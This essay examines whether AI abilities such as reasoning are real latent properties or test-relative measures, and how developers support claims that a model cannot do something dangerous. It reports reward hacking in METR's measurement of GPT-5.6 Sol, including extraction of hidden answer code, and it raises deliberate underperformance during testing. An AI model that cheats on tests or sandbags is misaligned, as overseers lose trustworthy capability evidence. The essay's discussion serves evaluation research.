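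The evidence favours the view that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, though it also adds some new ones. This is awkward for a realist who treats "reasoning ability" as one quantity, because that quantity seems to rise when measured by single attempts but often seems to fall when measured by repeated attempts. An instrumentalist can use pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, to predict what an ordinary user will get, and pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, for someone who can check hundreds of answers. The difference matters when safety tests try to elicit a model's abilities.

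### What damage can show

Ablation reverses the experiment by disabling part of the model. If this lowers θ by one unit and does nothing else, benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 should fall by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 standard deviations. But a fall in every score is weak evidence for a general ability, since general damage to the model would also lower every score. Researchers need to compare the losses with those from disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

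Selective damage is more informative. Suppose disabling one group of neurons cuts a model's reasoning score from 80% to 30% but leaves its coding score at 78%. Reasoning and coding might still depend on a single ability if the reasoning questions need more of it, just as a weak car battery may run the radio but fail to start the engine.

Suppose disabling a different group cuts coding to 35% and leaves reasoning at 77%. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation. Loss of a single ability can't explain both, just as a battery too weak to run the radio can't start the engine. Kovacs and Conway's argument from brain injuries has the same form.

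A double dissociation shows that reasoning and coding don't depend on exactly the same things to the same degree. A third group of neurons might still be essential to both, and a defender of general ability could say that the ability lies there.

Finding that ablating different parts of a model impairs different abilities does not show that the model has a separate part for each ability. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut reported that damaging one part of a small neural network for reading mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, while damaging another part mainly impaired its reading of abstract words. Both parts normally helped to read both kinds of words.

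Researchers who search for a dissociation can also find one by chance, because a language model has so many neurons that ablating some group of them will probably lower the score on one benchmark more than on another. To guard against this, researchers should choose the neurons using one set of questions and measure the damage on another set, preferably from a different benchmark of the same ability.

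In the best-known ablation study of this kind, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found language-selective units in 18 language models. They adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas, which compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of meaningless words. Disabling the language-selective units severely damaged performance on language tasks, but disabling randomly chosen units did not. They also looked for units specialised for reasoning or for understanding other people, and found them in only some models.

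These results support realism about language ability more than realism about reasoning. A model that can't understand a question will fail it even if its reasoning is intact, so we learn little about reasoning when a model fails both language and reasoning tests after its language units are ablated. We would learn much more from an ablation that impaired reasoning but not language.

Ablation could also help settle the dispute over reinforcement learning. Researchers could find neurons whose removal impairs a trained model's reasoning but not its language, then disable the same neurons in the base model. If the base model no longer produced its occasional correct solutions, both models would probably be relying on the same mechanism. If it still produced them, reinforcement learning would probably have created a new mechanism or shifted the reasoning to different neurons.

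## Natural kinds and the effect of labels on what they label

Researchers use fine-tuning and ablation to study a particular model. But evaluators use "reasoning" for an ability they expect to find in many models, including ones nobody has built yet. A discovery about one model's reasoning is more likely to apply to other models if reasoning is a natural kind.

Things can be grouped in countless ways, but philosophers reserve the term "natural kinds" for a few of these groupings, such as chemical elements and biological species, as Brzović explains in *Natural Kinds* (2018). If one sample of pure copper melts at 1,085°C, so will the next, but we can't infer the weight of one object in a kitchen drawer from the weight of another.

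According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, essentialists hold that each kind has an essence that all its members have and nothing else does. Every atom of copper has 29 protons, for example. Species fit this view badly, because individual blackbirds vary in almost every trait. They fit better with the account Boyd (1991) defends, on which a kind is a cluster of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Blackbirds share a song, a shape and a diet because they interbreed and live in similar places, and an albino blackbird is still a blackbird. *NK≠HPC* (Magnus 2014) argues that a natural kind need not be such a cluster. If so, reasoning could fail Boyd's conditions and still be a natural kind.

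### Do reasoning and coding qualify?

Coding is a kind in Boyd's sense only if skills such as writing functions and finding bugs occur together more reliably than either occurs with, say, knowledge of history. In Epoch AI's data, benchmarks in the same category correlate only slightly more than benchmarks in different ones. If coding is typical, it forms a cluster that is only slightly separate from other abilities. The case for reasoning is weaker. In the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, even tests of deductive reasoning depended only weakly on the factor called "reasoning". If nearly all abilities occur together, general capability is a better candidate for a kind than reasoning is.

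Something must also hold the cluster together. It could be machinery inside the models. Huan and colleagues give this some support, since their reinforcement learning on maths also produced gains in science and coding. It could also be developers' habits, since a company that wants a coding assistant will train it to write functions and to find bugs. Boyd's account seems to allow this kind of external cause, because a shared habitat also acts on blackbirds from outside. But a cluster that depends on developers' habits would break up if those habits changed.

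### Testing models with human categories

Psychologists already have categories of ability, and tests for each. Before they compare two groups on a test, they check for measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the construct in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain it with a factor model that includes an intercept:

x_j = α_j + λ_j θ + e_j

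The intercept α_j is the expected score on question j when θ is 0. If the test is invariant, a person and a language model with the same θ have the same chance of getting any given score. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) lists three steps for checking invariance.

| Step | What must match in the two groups | What a match allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions depend on which factor | Saying that the factors have the same overall pattern |
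| Metric | The loadings, λ_j | Comparing how the factor relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts, α_j | Comparing average scores |

Suppose a marking program takes 5 points off every language model because of its answer format. A person and a model with equal ability might then score 70 and 65. The test could pass the first two steps but would fail the third.

Sühr and colleagues compare using human tests on AI to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Their example is a statement from a personality questionnaire, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the statement had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance.

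Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people and ran them about 400 times on each of three GPT models. People who scored higher on honesty and humility scored lower on four dark traits, such as sadistic cruelty, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.57. In GPT-3.5 the correlations were positive, at about 0.4. In GPT-4 they were negative but mostly weaker than in people, so someone who looked only at these correlations might have concluded that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4.

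In the factor analysis, by contrast, the expected six-factor model produced no solution for GPT-4 and an impossible one for GPT-3.5, with correlations above 1. When Peereboom and colleagues let the data determine the factors, the first factor for both language models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, where agreeing lowers the score. A tendency to agree with everything could produce that pattern. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found such a tendency in three language models. Peereboom and colleagues did not formally test invariance, because that test requires the expected factors to appear in each group first. The six factors also fitted the human answers poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.75.

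Both studies compare differences among people with variation among runs of a single model. That is more like comparing a thousand people's answers to a questionnaire with the answers of one person who fills it in a hundred times. Borsboom's work on local homogeneity gives little reason to expect the same factors in both sets of answers, even when all of them come from humans. Both sets of researchers acknowledge that treating one model as a population is questionable. Their results show that the human factors don't describe how a GPT model's answers vary, but they don't show whether those factors describe how models differ from one another.

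*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing 50 models on 45 human questionnaires, on subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and values. The first principal component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores, and the second for 12.0%. The first component seems to reflect partly how readily a model agrees with statements about having feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers are. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on it and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, so it does not only reflect which company made the model.

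The 47.1% may overstate how much the questionnaires share, because Plisiecki and colleagues first reduced each questionnaire to one score, based on the main way models differed on it. This discarded much of what might have distinguished the questionnaires. Still, a high empathy score may mean something different in a model than in a person, and their comparison of different models is better evidence of this than repeated runs of one model.

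These studies cover personality. Abilities may carry over better, because a maths problem has the same correct answer whoever solves it. But the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found in models is stronger than the one in people, so the loadings probably differ. Sühr and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks are invariant across models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so training that raises accuracy by 10 percentage points adds about 176 correct answers in law but only about 30 in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues argue that it would be absurd to say that training a model on law had increased its general intelligence.

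There is still a good case for starting from human categories. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people mostly want to know whether models can do human work. Decades of research on human categories also provide definite predictions that models can fail, such as Freiesleben's example that reasoning should accompany working memory. A category invented to fit this year's leaderboard would provide fewer. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recommends using psychologists' methods to design new tests for AI, without reusing the human tests. Sühr and colleagues also want tests made for AI, but they expect some constructs to overlap with human ones. The two sides therefore disagree less than the slogan "stop evaluating AI with human tests" suggests. Both could treat a human category as a hypothesis and drop it if it fails.

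### Looping

The philosopher Ian Hacking liked Boyd's clusters but, in *On Boyd* (1991), resisted applying the idea of natural kinds to kinds of people. People can respond to being classified, and their response can change the class. Hacking called this the looping effect.

One of his examples is schizophrenia, which Laimann (2020) summarises in *Capricious Kinds*. When psychiatrists introduced the diagnosis, they regarded hearing voices as a minor symptom, so many patients reported it freely. About thirty years later, hearing voices was so common among patients that psychiatrists made it a major criterion. People then tried to avoid the diagnosis and stopped reporting voices, and psychiatrists gave the symptom less weight.

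Hacking thought that looping required awareness, which would exclude most things outside human society. Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, responds with the example of dogs. People probably chose the tamer wolves to breed. Over many generations this produced even tamer animals, and people needed new categories for them, such as "dog" and "golden retriever". The animals didn't need to know how people classified them. Developers similarly choose which training methods to keep and which models to build on, so a label can change language models even if it never appears in their training text.

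Labels could change AI models in at least three ways. One is that developers can aim at a named test, as Thomas Evans did in the 1960s with his program ANALOGY. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he worked out the abstract form of the problems in a human intelligence test and wrote the solution into the program. Developers of language models can do something similar by training on material that resembles a benchmark.

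Developers can also aim at a category of ability. "Claudiness" may be an example, since Epoch AI links it to Anthropic's decision to concentrate on agentic coding. "Reasoning model" may have become a similar target after OpenAI released o1, but it is hard to show that the label made a difference, since other developers might have copied o1's training just because it worked. The labels on benchmarks have certainly changed. Sühr and colleagues note that the BIG-Bench Hard paper didn't claim to measure any latent ability, but the paper on a later version described the original as a test of "general reasoning capabilities".

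Finally, models can learn about categories from text. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students on one psychological scale and asked them to predict the same students' answers on six others. The larger models reproduced the correlations between the scales but made them stronger than they were among the students. Those models have evidently learned which human traits are supposed to go together, but this doesn't show that their own abilities come to follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding numbers by carrying the 1, as textbooks do, but it used a different method. Text about a category may therefore affect how a model describes itself more than what it can do.

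### Looping and inflated scores

Training towards a benchmark often just inflates the score. Looping changes the abilities themselves, including how they correlate with one another, and people then revise their categories to fit.

Suppose there are two maths benchmarks, one public and one seen only by the evaluation team, and a coding benchmark. Each has a loading of 0.9 on the ability it is meant to measure, and maths and coding ability correlate at 0.67 across models. In the first scenario, some developers train on the public maths benchmark, which doubles the variance of its scores without changing any model's maths ability. In the second, some developers specialise in maths and others in coding, and the correlation between the two abilities falls to 0.33.

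| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation before | After score inflation | After specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public maths and unseen maths | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Public maths and coding | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Unseen maths and coding | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The correlation between public maths and coding falls in both cases, so we use the unseen benchmark to distinguish them. Its correlation with coding falls only if the abilities have changed. If every developer had gained the same number of points from training on the public questions, none of the correlations would have changed.

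A drop in the last row would still not prove looping. Evaluators would also need evidence that developers specialised because of the categories "maths" and "coding", and that people changed the categories in response. Krakauer's suggested weakening of the general factor would be a natural example if the evidence for it were stronger. Nobody seems to have documented a complete loop for an AI capability.

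### Can a made kind be real?

An ability may exist independently of the tests for it even if developers created it because evaluators had a word for it. Khalidi distinguishes a kind that exists only in people's minds from one that exists in the world but owes its existence to what people thought and did. Chemists made the element roentgenium by fusing bismuth with nickel, and perhaps none would exist if nobody had thought of making it, but its atoms are as real as any others. Similarly, a model that learned to reason because its developer wanted a high score would keep the ability if someone deleted every benchmark.

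Hacking's stronger objection is that such kinds are moving targets. If abilities keep regrouping, what we learned from last year's models may not apply to this year's, and a kind that doesn't support induction is not much use as a natural kind. Laimann discusses Ron Mallon's reply that we can know about a changing kind if our theories improve faster than the kind changes. On that view, the success of Ruan and colleagues' forecasts for newer models is mildly encouraging.

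Laimann thinks the speed of change matters less than whether we understand what causes it. In some bacteria, a single cell can grow within thirty hours into a population in which every letter of the genome has mutated thirty times. Biologists can still study these bacteria because they understand mutation and selection and can grow a single strain in the laboratory.

Laimann also points out that labels can keep a kind stable, and that this may be more misleading than change. Her example is a society that believes men and women have naturally different talents, brings them up accordingly, and then takes the resulting differences as proof. The same could happen with "reasoning". Suppose developers believe that maths and coding draw on a single ability, so they train their models on both, and developers with bigger budgets do more of this training. Scores in maths and coding will then rise together,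 and evaluators may take this as evidence for a single ability. They would discover the mistake only when someone trained a model on maths alone and its coding didn't improve.

Khalidi seems right that a made kind can be real, and that instability limits how far we can generalise about it but doesn't make induction impossible. If developers' habits hold an ability together, findings about it should apply to models from developers with the same habits, much as findings about sheepdogs apply to other sheepdogs but perhaps not to wolves. Evaluators also have an advantage over people who study dogs or psychiatric patients, because a model's stored weights don't change. If developers keep old models available, evaluators can give a new benchmark to models from two years ago and see whether the abilities have regrouped or only the tests have changed.

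## Safety thresholds and claims that a model cannot do something

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have to show that it can't do certain things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. This is harder than showing that a model can do something, because a model that fails a test might still succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more attempts.

### Thresholds and safety cases

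A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to take extra precautions. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of risk. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. In a document relating the framework to Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach.

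These thresholds are written in words, but most tests produce numbers, so OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. A group of its leaders then weighs the test results together with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model.

A developer can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to AI and describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, or that it could cause harm but can be trusted not to. For much more powerful systems, a developer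 might defer to credible AI advisers.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, works out the inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer lists ways in which a model could cause harm, derives proxy tasks from them, specifies how to run the tests, and connects the results to the main claim. Suppose the danger is that a novice uses a model to break into a hospital's network. A proxy task might be to break into a practice network with weaker defences. If the model can't do that, it should also fail to break into the hospital's network, provided that the practice network is easier to break into and the testers helped the model as much as the novice could.

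*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first but become unable to use them as models crossed the thresholds. This seems to be happening. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about Claude Opus 4.6, the tests meant to rule out dangerous autonomy were close to their limits, and the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The argument about misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and most of the others concern the models' alignment or the measures that would limit harm.

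### Two meanings of "lacks the capability"

A realist who says that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks means that a hidden property of the model is below some level. Tests can underestimate this property, so failing them is evidence of inability but not the same as inability. Philosophers who analyse capabilities as dispositions, such as Harding and Sharadin, hold the related view that a capable model would succeed if it tried.

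When an instrumentalist says that a model cannot carry out an attack, they mean that certain procedures have not produced a successful attack and will not produce one. A procedure includes the harness (the software that supplies the model's tools and manages its context), the prompts, any fine-tuning and the number of attempts. Evaluators call the search for the best procedure "elicitation".

Developers often use realist language. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI calling one test of scientific creativity "a useful proxy for this capability". An instrumentalist can read this, like Epoch AI's warning about its index, as a claim about how the model will do on other tasks.

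When a developer puts safeguards around a model, the claim that it cannot do something may be true in one of the two senses and false in the other. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block requests to write exploits, and an older model answers instead. A realist would say that both products contain a model that can write exploits. An instrumentalist can truthfully say that ordinary requests to Fable don't produce them. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the case for releasing Fable would then rest on control, because the model has the ability.

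Claims about what a product won't produce can also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that a model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. Between October and November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by testing for dangerous capabilities with versions of its models that almost never refuse.

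### What sixty failures show

Suppose evaluators give a model 60 randomly chosen hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, and it fails them all. If its true success rate on such tasks is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Lowering the 95% upper bound on a model's success rate to 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

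A success rate of 4.9% can be dangerous, because someone who made another 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate is probably lower, but even an evaluator who began by treating every success rate as equally likely should now put the chance of a success in the next 60 attempts at about 50%. A safety case therefore needs to show that the model will not succeed, which is a much stronger claim than that it did not succeed when tested.

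The calculation also assumes that the 60 trials are independent. If the evaluators had used 12 tasks with five attempts at each, and the model either always or never solves a given task, the repeated attempts would add no information and the bound would be 22%, the same as for 12 trials. Even with 60 separate tasks, the 4.9% is an average over the kind of task tested. The model might still solve one in 25 of these tasks every time, and an attacker needs only one such task.

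Most importantly, the bound applies only to the elicitation that the evaluators used. A thousand more failures with a bad harness would lower the bound but provide no evidence about how the model would perform with a good one. A model might also deliberately underperform when it suspects it is being tested, which would make its failures poor evidence on either reading.

### Going beyond the test

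To extend a claim that a model cannot do something from practice tasks to real attacks, a realist needs to show that one property governs performance on both, and to say what level of it is dangerous and how far the tests might underestimate it. Suppose an evaluator estimates a model's hacking ability at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.35, on a scale where real attacks become feasible at 2.2. The 95% upper bound is 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.35, or about 1.58. If better harnesses have raised earlier models' scores by as much as 0.5, adding that margin brings the bound to 2.08, just below the 2.2 threshold.

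Fine-tuning experiments can help set the margin, because they show how much ability a model reveals after further training. The figure of 2.2 is harder to justify, because nobody can observe the level at which attacks on hospitals become feasible until some model has reached it. Experts have to infer that level from what attacks seem to require.

An instrumentalist can do without the scale but needs evidence that the tests resemble what attackers will do, including attackers with tools that don't exist yet. If new harnesses have tripled earlier models' success rates, the evaluator could multiply the 4.9% by three and plan for about 15%. The evaluator can set this margin without believing in a hidden level, but must assume that the next improvement will resemble past ones. A factor learned from puzzle games may be a poor guide to cyberattacks.

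### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. The result depended on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
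|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as robust. The choice of rule can also affect how the model compares with others. Under the usual rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

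A realist can say that the model has some definite ability to do long software tasks without cheating, and that none of the rules for scoring cheating measures it well. Counting every cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task without cheating, which nobody knows. Discarding the cheats leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes treats stolen answers as if the model had worked them out. The obvious remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR thinks that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help.

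An instrumentalist can ask what the number is for. A company deciding how much work to hand over to a model should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about a model breaking into computers should be interested in the cheats themselves, since finding a way into hidden files is close to the dangerous skill. This seems a better use of the existing data than asking which number is the true one. But it doesn't make the realist's question pointless, because a model that cheats when it can may also be able to do the work honestly when it can't cheat.

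METR still judged that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which requires fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could cite a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes) and the lack of risky changes to the model's design or training. As time horizons become harder to measure, such judgments depend more on the assumption that models improve gradually. The trend supports that assumption, but Anthropic's risk report lists possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation.

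### One model, two harnesses

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The scores reflect how few actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize used two harnesses, as it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

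| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changed results by up to 45 percentage points with the Standard harness but only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. Someone who tested Astra only at low effort with the Standard harness might have concluded that it could hardly play these games.

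Both the model and the software around it (the harness) contributed to Astra's 99.9% score, though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model and the headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness. OpenAI tried similar settings with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra's scores came from different games, so the comparison is rough, but the harness clearly helps both models and doesn't bring the weaker one anywhere near 99.9%. OpenAI itself observed in July that benchmarks rarely measure models in isolation.

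Astra can't be scored without a harness, because something has to pass the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The boundary between model and harness isn't always clear. In a third harness, which let Astra run code, it wrote programs for each game, including one for finding its way through a maze, so Astra had itself written part of the software that helped it play.

The capability seems to belong to the model but to hold only under certain conditions. Astra can play these games very well if it keeps its reasoning between moves, and this is a fact about Astra because Sol plays much less well under similar conditions. A realist can accept this, but can no longer assign the model a single level of ability across all harnesses. If a threshold were set at 80% on this benchmark, the same weights would be above it in one harness and below it in the other.

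Safety depends on what a model can do with the best harness a dangerous user could build. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability already refers to a model with tools, and its framework calls for testing with the best available harnesses. OpenAI also treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get from the model.

### "Cannot rule out" and "not met"

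A developer can act on a safety threshold before it establishes whether a model has the capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

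On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold "with the right tools and access". Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

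Realists and instrumentalists can agree on such demonstrations, because a model that has done something can do it. A negative claim covers every procedure someone might try, so one success can refute it. The designation also required a generalisation, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and OpenAI describes expert-led attacks on only a few. Later results for another model make that generalisation less surprising. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, as Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI says this model helped to develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel.

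Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns developing novel ones. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model met CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people working without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports participants made with Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5. In an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how novel an idea was.

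Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks how high the numbers would have had to be to change it. An instrumentalist should press this objection, because a claim of inability predicts nothing if no result would overturn it. A realist can reply that no single score captures the ability to develop a new weapon, and that developers could train a model to stay just under a published limit. This justifies using judgment, but Anthropic could still say in advance what kinds of result would count against its conclusion. OpenAI comes closer to satisfying both sides because it chooses scores in advance and then makes a final judgment.

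Judging "with some uncertainty" that a model has not met a threshold may not differ much from being unable to rule out that it has. OpenAI and Anthropic placed the burden of proof differently, and this difference has nothing to do with realism. OpenAI took precautions because it lacked good enough evidence that Astra was below the threshold, while Anthropic accepted some uncertainty about whether its models were. The evidence on Astra was also more alarming, and Anthropic already blocks most biology research tasks in the widely available version of its model.

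ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that an earlier definition of the CB-2 threshold described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the newer one requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this change a clarification. A realist would accept that description if both versions describe the same ability and the newer one is more precise. But a model could give a moderately resourced team a great deal of help without replacing a leading specialist. If this summary is accurate, a model might cross the old threshold and not the new one, which would make them different thresholds for realists and instrumentalists alike.

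### Can a policy be neutral?

Realism gives a developer a reason to keep testing for a capability after a model has failed to show it. If the model has a hidden level of capability that the tests may underestimate, it makes sense to try better tools, fine-tune the model, and leave a safety margin. An instrumentalist whose claim is limited to the procedures already tried has less reason to do any of this. That claim is easy to check, but it doesn't cover what happens when an attacker tries a different procedure.

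Realism can also produce too little caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the risk is low partly because the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This ranks models on one scale, much as the general indices do. The comparison would be reassuring if the scale represented a single ability behind every dangerous task, but if there are several abilities, a model could be weaker overall and still better at the one a particular dangerous task requires. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 directly, so its conclusion didn't depend on the ranking alone.

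Developers can avoid much of the dispute between realists and instrumentalists by stating exactly what they claim in their policies. For example, both sides could accept a report that a model failed all 60 randomly chosen tasks with a certain harness and budget, so its success rate on such tasks is probably below 4.9%. The developer could add that better harnesses have tripled scores before, so it is planning for a success rate of 15%, and that it will test again if someone publishes a better harness.

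Suppose a developer says that a model "lacks the capability" to do certain tasks, and a month after release someone builds a new harness with which the model succeeds on 40% of them. A realist would say that the developer's claim was always false. An instrumentalist who had meant only the old harness would say that it was true and still is. A regulator who wants to penalise false safety claims can't accept both answers. The regulator could instead require developers to make claims about what any user with a given budget could get the model to do within a year of release. The 40% result would then refute the claim on either reading.

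A rule like this makes the policy neutral about what a capability is, but developers would still need reasons to believe that their claims will hold for a year. Realists would look for those reasons by trying harder to elicit the capability and by studying the model's internals. Instrumentalists would put more effort into imitating attackers and checking how earlier forecasts turned out. Few developers can do all of this thoroughly for every model, so their view of what a capability is may still affect which dangers they find.
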